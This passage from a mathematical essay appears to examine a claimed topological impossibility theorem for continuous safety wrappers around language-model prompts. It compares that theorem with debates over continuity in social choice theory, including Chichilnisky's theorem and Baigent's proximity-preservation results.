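Some countable spaces are both connected and Hausdorff, though these are harder to construct than ones that are only connected. *A universal coregular countable second-countable space* (Banakh and Stelmakh, 2020) describes a famous example, the Golomb space. Its points are the positive integers, and its open sets are unions of progressions a, a + b, a + 2b, …, where a and b share no factor except 1. Numbering the token strings 1, 2, 3, … transfers this topology to V*, which makes V* a connected Hausdorff space.

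*Binary Relations in Mathematical Economics* (Khan and Uyanık, 2020) notes that every continuous real-valued function on this space, and on three similar ones, is constant, so a continuous harm score still cannot distinguish between prompts. It traces the general question of which spaces admit non-constant continuous real-valued functions to Pavel Urysohn in 1925. It also shows that replacing the score with a ranking does not help. Suppose we only compare prompts, judging for any two whether one is more harmful or both are equally harmful, in a consistent and continuous way. On a countable connected space, a continuous score would represent this ranking. Since every such score is constant, the ranking must treat all prompts as equally harmful.

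Connectedness and informative scores are nearly incompatible on a countable set. Banakh and Stelmakh point out that if, for any two points in a countable space, some continuous real-valued function takes different values at them, then the space is totally disconnected, meaning no subset with more than one point is connected.

A version of the theorem does hold on the Golomb space, however, if we drop the score. Let the safe region S be any open set that is neither empty nor the whole space, and let D be continuous and leave every prompt in S unchanged. As in the boundary proof, the fixed points of D form a closed set containing S. Since S is not closed, D also leaves some prompt outside S unchanged, so no perfect continuous wrapper exists.

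This is a true impossibility theorem about token strings, but its notion of continuity has nothing to do with wording, so it isn't what people mean when they ask that similar prompts receive similar treatment. Suppose the odd-numbered strings are the safe ones. Every open progression that contains an even number has an odd step b, so it also contains odd numbers. The closure of the safe region is therefore the whole space, and a continuous wrapper that leaves the odd-numbered strings unchanged must leave every string unchanged. Listing the strings in a different order changes which wrappers are continuous.

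Even this version does not hold for a model with a maximum prompt length, which has only finitely many possible prompts. In a finite Hausdorff space, for each point x and every other point y, some open set contains x but not y. For a given x, the intersection of these finitely many sets is open and contains only x. So the space is discrete, and the perfect wrapper from the start of the section is continuous.

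### Distances between embedding vectors

A countable set with more than one point, such as the set of token strings, is disconnected under any metric. This includes metrics based on the embedding vectors, or lists of numbers, that a language model assigns to tokens. Such metrics are a more natural choice than counting edits because they may reflect meaning better. DeVito and Parker give the following argument. Let p and q be two strings at distance r. Since there are only countably many strings, there is some positive t < r such that no string is at distance t from p. The strings closer to p than t and those farther away are then two open sets that split the space.

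A connected space must also include the points between the vectors. *Continuous Relaxation (Tietze Bridge)*, a page on the Defense Trilemma's website, answers the objection that real language models are discrete. It extends the observed scores to such a space, where the boundary theorem applies. The extension exists by the Tietze extension theorem, a standard result about extending continuous functions from a closed set to a larger space.

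The same data also fit a discrete space containing only the prompts in the data, and a perfect wrapper exists on that space. This counts against the page's conclusion that the impossibility is "a property of the data". The connectedness comes from the points the modeller added. If no prompt scores exactly τ, the fixed point z must be one of these added points, because z scores τ.

A continuous wrapper on the larger space can succeed on every actual prompt. Suppose the website's four prompts, with scores 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, are placed on the interval [0,1] at their scores, and let f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. Let D(x) = x up to 0.5, then decrease linearly to 0.12 at x = 0.76 and stay at 0.12 after that. D is continuous, leaves every safe point unchanged and maps both unsafe prompts to the first safe one. It fails only at 0.5, where there is no prompt.

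The same construction works for any finite set of prompts in a Euclidean space, with any continuous score, provided at least one prompt is safe and none scores exactly τ. Let D leave every point with f(x) ≤ τ unchanged and send each unsafe prompt to a safe prompt s. This defines D on a closed set, and D is continuous there because each unsafe prompt lies at a positive distance from the points with f(x) ≤ τ. The Tietze theorem, applied to each coordinate, extends D continuously to the rest of the space. *From Discrete to Continuous* uses the Tietze theorem to carry the impossibility over to continuous models, but the same theorem also gives a wrapper that makes every real prompt safe. The wrapper may have to be very steep where safe and unsafe prompts lie close together, but a continuous function can be arbitrarily steep.

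A mixed model, in which the wrapper reads vectors but writes tokens, fails for another reason. DeVito and Parker prove that every continuous function from a path-connected space (one where a continuous path joins any two points) to a countable space whose single points are closed is constant. Euclidean space is path-connected, and single token strings are closed under any metric, so a continuous wrapper from vectors to token strings would answer every prompt with the same string. *Formal Framework* counts "a tokenizer that varies continuously on edits" among the reasons to treat real systems as continuous. Every tokeniser is continuous if texts form a discrete space, but if paths join all texts, the only continuous tokenisers are those that turn every text into the same tokens.

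### Perfect wrappers that nobody can build

The perfect wrappers in these arguments are functions that may be impossible to compute. To build one, an engineer would need to know for every prompt whether the model's response is safe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 strings of exactly 1,000 tokens, far too many to list in a table of verdicts. A real filter has to estimate the score, and its errors may let dangerous prompts through. We can't tell how many from the countability argument. So the fact that the theorem doesn't apply to token strings is not evidence that anyone can build a good wrapper.

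A continuous model can be a useful approximation of something discrete. Engineers can accurately calculate the flow of water through a pipe as if water were continuous, because the pipe is so much wider than a molecule. This would also work for prompts if a single edit changed the score and the rewrite only slightly, but one word can turn a harmless question into a dangerous one.

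## The dispute over continuity in social choice

Economists have argued for more than forty years over whether a continuous model is appropriate for representing people's preferences. The argument concerns a theorem about aggregation rules. Like the Defense Trilemma, it shows that no function can meet three conditions at once, one of which is continuity.

### Chichilnisky's theorem

Suppose two neighbours have to agree on where to move a bus stop. Each wants it moved in a certain direction, the farther the better. We can draw each neighbour's preference as an arrow in that direction. The arrow's length does not affect how the neighbour ranks locations, so we can set it to 1, and the possible preferences then form a circle. An aggregation rule F takes the neighbours' directions p and q and returns a direction F(p,q) as their joint preference.

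The rule is anonymous if F(p,q) = F(q,p), so it doesn't matter which voter holds which preference. It is unanimous if F(p,p) = p. Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, proved that no rule on the circle is continuous, anonymous and unanimous at once. The same holds for more than two voters, and on higher-dimensional spheres, which arise when options vary in more than two respects.

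The obvious rule is to add the two arrows and rescale the sum to length 1. It fails when the neighbours want exactly opposite directions, because the sum is then zero. When the directions are almost opposite, a small change in one can nearly reverse the result. If one neighbour wants north and the other wants 1° east of south, the result is almost due east. If the second neighbour turns by 2°, to 1° west of south, the result becomes almost due west.

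Lauwers shows with examples that any two of the conditions are compatible. A rule that always returns north is continuous and anonymous. Averaging the angles, measured from 0° up to 360°, is anonymous and unanimous but not continuous, because neighbours at 1° and 359° nearly agree and yet get 180°. A third rule rescales the sum ‖p − q‖·p + (2 − ‖p − q‖)·q to length 1, where ‖p − q‖ is the distance between the tips of the arrows. It is continuous and unanimous but not anonymous, because it returns the first neighbour's direction when the two are directly opposed.

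The proof uses winding numbers. Let g be a continuous function from the circle to itself. As p travels once around the circle, g(p) ends where it began, so it makes a whole number of net turns, called the winding number of g. The winding number is 1 for g(p) = p, 0 for a constant function, and 2 for the function that doubles the angle. Changing g gradually cannot alter its winding number, because a whole number cannot change gradually.

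Now suppose that F meets all three conditions and that both neighbours start out facing north.

1. Let the first neighbour turn once around while the second stays put. The joint preference makes some whole number of turns, a.
2. Let the second neighbour turn once around while the first stays put. By anonymity the joint preference passes through the same directions as before, so it again makes a turns.
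3. Let both turn together. By unanimity the joint preference turns with them, exactly once.
4. Change this joint journey gradually. Let the second neighbour set off a little later and the first arrive a little earlier, until the first has finished before the second begins. The joint preference still makes one turn in total. But the neighbours now turn one after the other, so it makes a + a turns.

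Hence 2a = 1, which no whole number satisfies. Chichilnisky (1983), in *Social choice and game theory*, ends her version of this proof by remarking that the equations would make 1 an even number. With n voters the equation becomes na = 1, and on higher spheres the degree, which generalises the winding number, replaces a.

She also connects the result to fixed points. A rule with all three properties would exist if and only if some continuous function from a disc to itself had no fixed point. L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem, which extends the fixed-point theorem for the interval to discs, rules out such a function.

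Real preferences are rarely so simple, and a neighbour might want the stop to go north from one place and east from another. *Social Aggregation Rules and Continuity* (Chichilnisky, 1982) covers such preferences as long as the preferred direction varies smoothly from place to place. This more general theorem follows from the result for the circle, because any rule for smooth preferences would also give a rule on the circle. One could apply it only to neighbours whose preferred direction is the same everywhere and read off the joint direction at one fixed place.

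### Preference spaces without holes

The proof depends on the hole in the circle. If both neighbours want some direction between north and east, their preferences lie within a quarter of the circle, so their arrows never cancel, and adding and rescaling them works. Chichilnisky and Heal (1983) generalised this observation in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, showing that a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule exists for every number of voters if and only if the space of preferences is contractible. They present contractibility as a generalisation of older conditions under which majority voting works well, such as single-peakedness, where every voter has a favourite point on a line and likes options less the farther they lie from it.

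Lauwers states the theorem only for path-connected, parafinite CW-complexes. A CW-complex is a space built from points by attaching segments, discs, balls and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and it is parafinite if it has only finitely many pieces of each dimension.

One can build a rule on a contractible space of this kind by placing the space inside a larger convex one, where averages always exist. The average of several preferences may fall outside the original space, but a retraction maps it back. On the quarter circle, the average of two different arrows is too short to reach the arc, and rescaling lengthens it until it does.

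For the converse, suppose the space contains a loop that cannot shrink to a point. The turn-counting argument shows that a rule for n voters makes the loop equivalent to n repetitions of some other loop. If there is a rule for every n, the loop is divisible by every whole number. In a space with finitely many pieces of each dimension, only a loop that shrinks to a point has this property. The same reasoning excludes holes of higher dimension, and a CW-complex without holes is contractible.

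Weinberger (2002), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, sharpened the criterion for spaces built from finitely many pieces by proving that a rule for even one number of voters, such as two, forces the space to be contractible. Weinberger also proved that some non-contractible spaces built from infinitely many pieces admit rules for every number of voters. Samaga (2018), in *On the homotopy type of choice spaces*, gives a short proof of the main results, which shows that the groups describing the holes in these spaces behave like the rational numbers, where one can divide by any positive whole number.

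The restrictions matter for discrete inputs. Lauwers mentions the set of rational numbers, which is not contractible but has a good rule, since the average of rational numbers is rational. This does not contradict the theorem, because the set is not path-connected. Any path-connected CW-complex with more than one point is uncountable, so the criterion does not apply to countable sets of preferences with two or more members.

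With the discrete topology, all three conditions are trivial to satisfy. Suppose voters rank three candidates, and the six possible strict rankings are listed in alphabetical order. The rule that picks whichever submitted ranking comes first on the list is anonymous, unanimous and automatically continuous, although it is a poor voting rule because one voter can overrule a million. Chichilnisky's theorem therefore fails for a discrete set in the same way as the boundary theorem for wrappers.

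However, the wrapper theorem needs only a connected space, whereas Chichilnisky's needs one with a hole. On the interval [0,1], which is connected and contractible, averaging is a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule, but no continuous wrapper can be both utility-preserving and complete.

### Why ask for continuity?

According to Lauwers, Chichilnisky's continuity axiom is meant to keep small errors in reporting or observing preferences from greatly changing the result. He also describes a more pragmatic side to her defence. In a 1991 article, she held that social choice theory would gain from closer ties to the rest of economics, and that nobody should hesitate to use topology if it helps.

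The worry about errors is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't show how often they would matter. A rule that is continuous except at a few rare combinations of preferences violates the axiom just as much as one that jumps everywhere. Adding and rescaling is discontinuous only where the neighbours are exactly opposed. If their directions are independent and all equally likely, the chance that they come within 1° of exact opposition is 2/360, or one in 180, which many towns would accept. But people who bother to set up a vote often disagree sharply, so direct opposition may be much more common than this.

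### A different notion of closeness

In 1990 the economists Le Breton and Uriarte argued that the impossibility depends on the topology. One of their examples, which Lauwers reproduces, counts complete indifference as a possible preference. The neighbours' collective preference is then the rescaled sum of their arrows, or indifference if the sum is zero.

Allowing indifference changes nothing under the usual distance. Indifference is a separate point at the centre of the circle, at distance 1 from every direction, so a continuous rule cannot move between indifference and a direction. Le Breton and Uriarte instead use a topology in which the only open set containing indifference is the whole space. The rule is then continuous, because continuity holds automatically at the combinations where the rule returns indifference. It is also anonymous and unanimous.

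This topology is not Hausdorff, and it treats every preference as arbitrarily close to indifference. A swing from east to west does not violate continuity as long as indifference lies between them. That seems a lot to give up for continuity, but Le Breton and Uriarte pointed out that the topology Chichilnisky had used for preferences with points of indifference is not Hausdorff either. Huang (2009), in *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?*, found a worse defect in Chichilnisky's topology. A sequence of preferences can converge even though the same sequence without its first member does not, so continuity has no consistent meaning there.

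Chichilnisky had a different reason to exclude indifference from the outcomes. In *Social choice and game theory* she objected that a society indifferent between all options has not solved its problem. The neighbours would still not know where to put the bus stop. They could toss a coin, but then chance rather than the rule would determine the location.

Le Breton and Uriarte also obtained two possibility results with the topology of closed convergence, a standard tool in the theory of markets. In this topology, roughly, two people's preferences are close if they would make similar choices from every budget. One result covers strictly quasi-concave preferences, under which a mixture of two equally good options is better than either. In a rejoinder of the same year, *Topological social choice*, they explained that they had wanted to find out how sensitive Chichilnisky's theorem is to how one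 models preferences, and stressed that they did not reject her approach.

Baigent and Huang were not satisfied with either side's topology. Le Breton and Uriarte had defended theirs by its popularity in economics, and Baigent and Huang replied that "vices are popular, as well as virtues". The topology is popular in economics because shoppers reveal their preferences by what they buy, so it makes sense to call two preferences close if they lead to similar purchases. That reason does not carry over to social choice, where a voter's ranking of possible societies need not lead to any individual choice. Chichilnisky's topologies depend on smoothness, but Baigent and Huang could think of no question in social choice that requires smooth preferences.

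More generally, Baigent and Huang wanted to study the effect of small changes in a finite framework, using a distance between rankings. Social choice theorists like to justify their concepts with axioms, and nobody had given axioms for a topology on preferences. Kemeny and Snell had published axioms in 1962 for a distance between rankings of finitely many options. This distance, which Lewis Carroll had already used in the nineteenth century, counts the comparisons on which two rankings differ. Baigent and Huang allowed that topology might contribute much to other questions in the field.

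Chichilnisky and Heal's best reply is that very little of the topology matters. According to Lauwers, they need to assume only that preferences with a constant direction have the ordinary topology of the circle or sphere. That assumption is hard to fault in the bus stop example, where 44° and 45° are obviously close. But the reply does not help with finite rankings, which have no such directions.

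### Finite options, continuous preferences

For Lauwers, whether continuity is a reasonable requirement depends on the options. He calls it an "empty device" for a list of candidates, but finds it natural when the options fill a region of space, where smooth preferences over them can be too close to tell apart.

This division works for rankings but not for ratings. Suppose voters rate three candidates with real numbers, only the relative sizes of the gaps matter, and no voter rates all three equally. We can shift each voter's ratings so that they sum to zero and rescale them to length 1. Triples of numbers that sum to zero form a plane, and those of length 1 form a circle in it, so Chichilnisky's theorem applies to an election with three candidates. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, also by Chichilnisky, proves an impossibility of this kind for finitely many options.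 It also shows that suitable rules exist for infinitely many discrete options.

A theorem can require a continuum even when people choose between discrete options, because the requirement applies to the function's domain. For an aggregation rule, the domain is the set of possible preferences, which may be rankings or ratings. For a wrapper, it is the set of prompts, which are discrete token strings even if the score can take any real value.

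### Where does the jump occur?

Huang's later work locates the discontinuity more precisely. He splits an aggregation rule into two steps. The first combines the individual preferences into a social utility function, which assigns each option a number. The second discards the numbers and keeps only the ranking. Huang proves that the first step can be continuous and anonymous while satisfying the strong Pareto condition, which implies unanimity. For each voter, he bases an option's utility on the size of the set of options the voter considers worse, with a correction for regions of indifference, and then averages the utilities across voters. The discontinuity therefore has to come from the second step.

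In the bus stop example, the neighbours could average their arrows without rescaling. If one arrow points north and the other points 1° east of south, the average points east but has a length of only about 0.009. If the second arrow then moves 2° to the west, the average becomes an equally short arrow pointing west. This is a tiny change in utility, and it looks like a reversal only because rescaling discards the length.

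Huang concludes that the impossibility has nothing to do with aggregation itself. That is true of utilities, but the neighbours still have to choose where to move the bus stop. If they move it as far as they can in the direction of the arrow, a tiny change in one neighbour's preferences can send it to the opposite end of town. When that happens, choosing the wrong end loses them little average utility, because each step east or west hardly changes it.

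Huang's second proposal keeps the ranking as the output but uses a coarser topology for social preferences than for individual ones. A sequence of social preferences converges to a limit if every strict comparison in the limit eventually holds along the sequence. Under this topology, continuous, anonymous and unanimous rules exist. Jones, Zhang and Simpson proved this in 2003 for preferences with a constant direction, and Huang extended it to general preferences. He argues that individuals cannot notice their own extremely weak preferences, whereas the procedure that combines preferences can be far more precise. But he leaves open whether the coarser topology is the better model.

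Chen and Huang (2017), in *Existence Theorems of Continuous Social Aggregation for Infinite Discrete Alternatives*, obtained the same results for an infinite list of options x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Their example of how the two topologies differ also shows what is odd about the coarser one. Suppose society's preference between x₁ and x₂ reverses every day, forever, while the rest of its ranking stays fixed. In the coarser topology this sequence of rankings converges, even though society never settles on a preference between x₁ and x₂. It converges to a ranking in which the two are equally good, because that ranking makes no strict comparison between them.

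### Three meanings of "artifact"

People who dismiss a topological impossibility as an artifact of the model may be making any of three objections, each of which needs a different answer: the result uses the wrong topology, it uses the wrong space, or one of its axioms is unjustified.

The *wrong topology* objection is that the theorem is about the right objects but uses a poor measure of their closeness. Le Breton and Uriarte raise it as a test of the theorem's robustness, and Huang raises it when he proposes a coarser topology for social preferences. Baigent and Huang go further and doubt that any topology on preferences can be well justified. To answer the objection, a defender must justify one topology without relying on the theorem it yields. For wrappers on token strings, no topology would help the defender, because none satisfies all the premises of the boundary theorem.

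The *wrong space* charge is that the theorem is about objects other than the ones we care about. Baigent and Huang make this charge when they ask for a finite framework, and Lauwers accepts it for rankings of discrete candidates. Huang's complaint that Chichilnisky separates indifference from the other preferences is partly the same charge, because removing indifference, the centre of the circle, removes the point where opposed voters could compromise. The wrong space charge is the strongest of the three against the wrapper theorem, because token strings are countable and the theorem needs an uncountable space.

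The *unjustified axiom* objection is that a good rule need not be continuous even if the space and the topology are right. Baigent and Huang expressly leave aside whether small changes should be allowed to have large effects, and object only to using a topology to express that idea. Lauwers defends the continuity axiom for a continuum of options. Huang comes closer to the objection when he suggests that continuous social utilities may be all we should ask for. Baigent returned to the question in 2010 because all the main results in his handbook chapter depend on continuity. These include Chichilnisky's theorem, a conflict between respecting unanimous strict preferences and denying everyone a veto, and a proof that respecting those preferences gives somebody the power to manipulate the outcome. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for rankings has no continuity axiom, but Baigent presents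 a topological proof of it in the same chapter and calls the proof "remarkable".

A finite theorem avoids the first two objections if it uses the real objects and a distance that people can agree on. Baigent had already proved one in 1987, with proximity preservation in place of continuity. But such a theorem still has to assume a limit on how sharply the output may change, and a critic can ask why a good rule or filter should obey that limit.

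## A finite substitute for continuity: preserving proximity

Baigent's 1987 theorem is about voters who rank finitely many options, and it requires only a distance between rankings, usually the Kemeny distance. If we treat a ranking as the set of all pairs (x, y) in which x is at least as good as y, the Kemeny distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that belong to exactly one of them. When there are no ties, each pair of options that two voters rank in opposite order adds 2 to the distance, so we can halve it and count those pairs instead. The ranking tea, coffee, juice is then 1 away from coffee, tea, juice and 3 away from juice, coffee, tea.

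A profile lists one ranking for each voter, and the distance between two profiles is the sum of the distances between each voter's old and new ranking. An aggregation rule F preserves proximity if, for all profiles p, q and r,

d(p,q) < d(p,r) implies d(F(p),F(q)) ≤ d(F(p),F(r)).

As Huang states it, the condition is that a smaller change never has a larger effect. Lauwers prints a strict inequality in the conclusion too, which would exclude even a rule that always returns the same ranking.

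Baigent proved that no rule is anonymous, unanimous and proximity-preserving. The theorem holds for any distance between rankings, as long as the distances are summed across voters. *Social Welfare Functions which preserve distances* (Grafe and Grafe, 2001) extends it to a much broader class of distances and to infinitely many voters. *Preservation of Proximity and Merging Functions* (Lahiri, 2000) proves a similar result for elections in which each voter names one candidate and the winner needs at least one vote.

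### Majority rule fails

Suppose three friends are choosing between the cinema and the theatre. Let a be the ranking with the cinema first and b the ranking with the theatre first, so that a and b are 1 apart. In the profile (a,a,b), the majority prefers the cinema. If the second friend switches to b, the profile becomes (a,b,b), which is 1 away from the original, and the theatre wins. If the second and third friends swap rankings instead, the profile becomes (a,b,a), which is 2 away from the original, and the cinema still wins. The smaller change in the profile has the larger effect on the outcome, so majority rule does not preserve proximity.

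Majority rule between two options is about as uncontroversial as a voting rule can be, so this counts against the axiom. Eckert and Lane (2002), in *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices*, used the same idea in a general proof. They replaced unanimity with non-imposition, which requires only that the rule has at least two different outcomes. They also counted one profile as farther from the original than another if at least one voter had moved farther and nobody had moved less far. This avoided adding up distances, which would assume that we can compare the size of one voter's change of mind with another's.

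Suppose voter i copies the ranking of another voter j, who disagrees with i. If the two traded rankings instead, i would make the same change and j would change as well, so the new profile would be farther from the original. By anonymity, the trade doesn't change the outcome, so by proximity preservation, copying doesn't change it either. The same is true of reversing a copy. Voter i can get from any ranking to any other by copying j and then moving from j's ranking to the new one, which is a copy in reverse. No change by any voter therefore affects the outcome, so an anonymous rule that preserves proximity gives the same outcome for every profile.

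### Huang's proof without anonymity

In *Abstract Aggregations and Proximity Preservation*, Baigent and Eckert (2004) replaced anonymity with a condition against vetoes. Huang uses neither condition and, for three or more voters, requires only that every possible outcome results from some unanimous profile. Even a rule that reverses whatever everybody agrees on meets this requirement.

Dictatorships also meet this condition, so they must violate proximity preservation. If the first of three voters is the dictator, moving from (a,a,a) to (b,a,a) changes one vote and flips the outcome, while moving from (a,a,a) to (a,b,b) changes two votes and leaves the outcome the same. In Chichilnisky's theorem, by contrast, dictatorships satisfy continuity and unanimity, and only anonymity excludes them.

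Huang's proof changes one voter at a time. Suppose F preserves proximity and meets his requirement.

1. If two profiles x and y have the same outcome, every profile that is closer to x than y is must have that outcome as well, because the right-hand side of the condition is 0.
2. Choose rankings a and b such that the profile with everyone at a and the profile with everyone at b have different outcomes. Go from the first to the second by switching one voter at a time. Each step has length d(a,b).
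3. At a profile x along the way, k voters hold a and N − k hold b. Some unanimous profile, with everyone at c, has the same outcome as x. Its distance from x is k·d(a,c) + (N − k)·d(b,c). The distances d(a,c) and d(b,c) add up to at least d(a,b), and with three or more voters one of them counts at least twice, so the total is more than d(a,b).
4. By step 1, the profiles just before and just after x have the same outcome as x. All profiles along the way therefore share one outcome, including the first and the last, which contradicts step 2.

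Huang remarks in a footnote that Baigent's own proof seems to have a problem when the number of voters is odd, and that the new proof fixes it. But step 3 of the new proof also has a gap. If only one voter still holds a, and c is b, then the distance is exactly d(a,b), not more. In this case x shares the outcome of the last profile, since c is b, but the proof does not link x to the profile before it. With four or more voters, applying step 3 to that earlier profile supplies the link. With three voters, the printed proof does not cover rules that follow the majority between a and b.

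The friends' trade of opinions completes the proof. By step 3, or directly if c is a, every profile with two voters at a and one at b has the same outcome as (a,a,a). So (a,a,b) and (a,b,a) share an outcome, although they are 2·d(a,b) apart. The profile (a,b,b) is only d(a,b) away from (a,a,b), so by step 1 it has that outcome too. But (a,b,b) also has the same outcome as (b,b,b), so (a,a,a) and (b,b,b) share an outcome, which is the same contradiction as before.

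Huang found that only one kind of rule is possible with two voters. It copies one voter's preference, possibly after relabelling, and it preserves proximity only if all preferences are equally far apart.

### A distance that ignores names

The trade of opinions counts as a change of 2 only because the distance depends on who holds which ranking. An anonymous rule's result doesn't depend on that, so perhaps the distance shouldn't either. Suppose we measure the distance between two profiles by the number of voters who would have to switch if we could first rearrange the voters freely. With two options, this is the difference in the number of votes for a.

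Majority rule now passes with three voters. Starting from two votes for a, one switch can flip the outcome, but the only change of size 2, which leaves no votes for a, also flips it. Starting from three votes for a, one switch doesn't change the outcome, and two or three switches flip it. The cases with one vote and no votes for a follow by symmetry.

With five voters it fails again. If a leads by three votes to two, one switch can flip the outcome, while two switches that make the vote unanimous do not. With four or more voters and only a and b as possible outcomes, every anonymous rule that isn't constant fails. Such a rule must give different outcomes for some k and k + 1 votes for a. Because there are at least four voters, some number of votes m differs from both by 2 or more. Proximity preservation requires the outcome at m to differ from the outcomes at both k and k + 1, which is impossible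 with two outcomes.

Eckert (2004), in *Proximity Preservation in an Anonymous Framework*, also reformulated the condition to respect anonymity, but found that it was still inconsistent with what he calls a very weak requirement. This requirement is that there be some minimal, non-trivial way to compensate for pivotal changes, which are changes that alter the outcome.

The three-to-two vote shows that names were only part of the problem. Some large changes reinforce the current outcome and some small ones overturn it, which proximity preservation does not allow.

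### Averaging fails too

Suppose two councillors each propose what percentage of a budget should go to parks, and the council takes the average. If both propose 50, the result is 50. If one then moves to 60 and the other to 40, the proposals change by 20 in total and the result stays at 50. If only one moves to 60, the proposals change by 10 in total and the result rises to 55. The smaller change in the proposals changes the result more, so averaging violates proximity preservation.

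Yet averaging has the smallest Lipschitz constant possible for a unanimous rule with two councillors, 1/2. It moves the result by at most half the total change in their proposals, and every unanimous rule must move the result by half the total change when both councillors switch from one shared proposal to another.

The reason is that if small changes must not have larger effects than large changes, then large changes must not have smaller effects than small ones. As Huang points out, a continuous function need not meet this requirement on large changes. Averaging, for example, is continuous, but two pairs of proposals can be far apart and still have the same average, so a large change from one pair to the other has no effect on the result.

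Huang finds that the condition is almost rigid on continuous spaces. If both spaces have a shortest path between any two points, as a plane does, a function from one onto the whole of the other can preserve proximity only if it multiplies all distances by the same number. A function from a region of the plane to a line can preserve proximity only if it sends the whole region to one point. Aggregation rules usually have to compress many preferences into one, so this rules out nearly all of them. On ordinary Euclidean spaces, proximity preservation also implies continuity.

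Even so, the condition does not limit how sharply a rule may react. A function that multiplies all distances by a million preserves proximity. The axiom therefore allows a small error in recording a preference to have a large effect, yet it excludes the rule that reacts least sharply.

Chichilnisky's theorem depends on holes in the space, so it allows averaging on an interval, which has none. Preserving proximity causes an impossibility even on an interval, so the finite theorem is not a discrete version of hers.

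### Comparing changes voter by voter

Huang proposed a weaker condition that avoids adding up distances. If every voter changes more between p and r than between p and q, the outcome must change at least as much between p and r as between p and q. He calls this "much weaker but clearly rational".

With two options and no ties, every rule satisfies the new condition, including majority rule, just as every rule is continuous in the discrete topology. A voter can only switch or stay, so every voter changes more in r than in q only if all of them switch in r and none switch in q. But then q is p, and the condition requires only that the outcome stay the same when the profile does, which is true of any rule.

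With more options, the condition is not empty, and it still excludes averaging. Suppose both councillors start by proposing 50. If they move to 70 and 30, each moves 20 points and the average stays at 50. If they instead both move to 60, each moves only 10 points, but the average rises to 60. A dictatorship always satisfies the condition, because the outcome changes exactly as much as the dictator's proposal does. It is hard to see why a condition that allows dictatorship but not averaging should be a principle of rational social choice.

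A different proximity condition depends on the direction of changes as well as their size. Duddy and Piggins (2009), in *Proximity by Numbers*, consider a group whose members each choose a number. If everyone else moves strictly closer to one member's number, the group's number must not move away from it. Averaging also violates this condition. Suppose three members choose 50, 20 and 80, so the average is 50. If the second moves to 49 and the third to 79, both are closer to the first member's 50, but the average rises to about 59.

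Duddy and Piggins (2011), in *The proximity condition*, proved that among rules that combine numbers and do not depend on the scale's zero point or unit, only dictatorships satisfy the condition. They proved the same for rules that combine rankings and satisfy a version of the Pareto criterion. They suggest three possible responses: the condition may not be attractive, some other requirement may have to be dropped, or the intuition behind the condition may need different axioms. The example with 50, 20 and 80 favours the first or the third. The average rises because the second member has given up a strong demand for a low number, and a rule that takes everybody into account should respond to that.

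### When a finite theorem answers the charge

*Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) cites Baigent's theorem as evidence that continuity conditions are not just harmless technicalities. That conclusion follows only if preserving proximity is a fair substitute for continuity, and the averaging example shows that it isn't.

To rebut the charge that a continuous impossibility theorem is an artifact, a finite one needs a premise that is about as weak as continuity and equally well justified. Huang suggests two criteria that help to check this. The result should not depend on a particular choice of distance, and many rules should satisfy the premise. Eckert and Lane's theorem does well on the first criterion but badly on the second, since majority rule and averaging both violate its premise. The result also depends on how strong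 the premise is. Lauwers reports that Baigent and Nitzan relaxed the proximity conditions in 1989 and obtained possibility results.

Proximity preservation also yields an impossibility theorem for wrappers on token strings, with a short proof. Suppose a perfect wrapper D turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt s. Since D leaves safe prompts unchanged, D(u) = D(s) = s. If D preserves proximity, it must also turn every prompt closer to s than u is into s. But if one of those prompts is a safe prompt t other than s, D must leave t unchanged, so D cannot preserve proximity.

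The school's wrapper, which turns "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" into "How does a door lock work?", violates the condition for this reason. Removing the question mark from the second question changes the wrapper's output by one token, because the wrapper leaves both versions unchanged. Replacing the second question with the first is a much larger edit, but it doesn't change the output, which is what the school wants.

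This theorem has true premises about real prompts and uses no topology, but it doesn't establish any limit on filters, because its condition forbids what a filter is for. The same objection may apply to the finite theorem of Bhatt and colleagues about wrappers that never send two prompts to the same output. A fairer counterpart to continuity would limit how far the output can move when the input changes by the smallest possible step. Averaging easily meets that condition, since a councillor who moves by one percentage point moves the result by half a point.

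## Holes in finite preference spaces

A limit on how far the output may move when the input changes by one small step can be stated without topology. On a finite set of preferences, such a limit can still lead to the same impossibility as Chichilnisky's theorem, because finite sets of preferences can have holes too. These holes appear in a space built to show which preferences fit together.

### Rankings as triangles

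A simplicial complex is a family of finite nonempty sets that contains every nonempty subset of each member. The members are called simplices, and their elements are called vertices. We can draw a simplex with two vertices as a line segment, one with three as a filled triangle, and one with four as a solid tetrahedron. The nonempty subsets of {1, 2, 3} form a filled triangle. If we leave out {1, 2, 3} itself, only the three sides remain, and they surround a hole.

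Baryshnikov's *Unifying impossibility theorems* (1993) uses such complexes to prove Arrow's theorem. The vertices are verdicts on pairs of alternatives, such as "a above b", and a set of verdicts forms a simplex if they all hold in some ranking. Three alternatives give six verdicts, two for each pair, and the six strict rankings give six triangles. For example, the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c gives the triangle with vertices "a above b", "b above c" and "a above c". Two rankings that differ only by a swap of neighbours share two verdicts, so their triangles share a side. The six triangles therefore form a ring-shaped band. The verdicts "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a" can't all hold in one ranking, so the triangle between them is not filled in. Its three sides form one edge of the band, and the sides of the triangle for the reverse cycle form the other.

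With n alternatives, the complex can be deformed continuously into a sphere of dimension n − 2, which is a circle for three alternatives and the surface of a ball for four. *A Topological Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Baryshnikov and Root, 2023) explains the hole by giving each alternative a utility. The verdict "a above b" corresponds to the region where a has more utility than b. Together, these regions cover everything except the points where all utilities are equal. Since the regions and their overlaps are convex, the complex has the same holes as the union of the regions.

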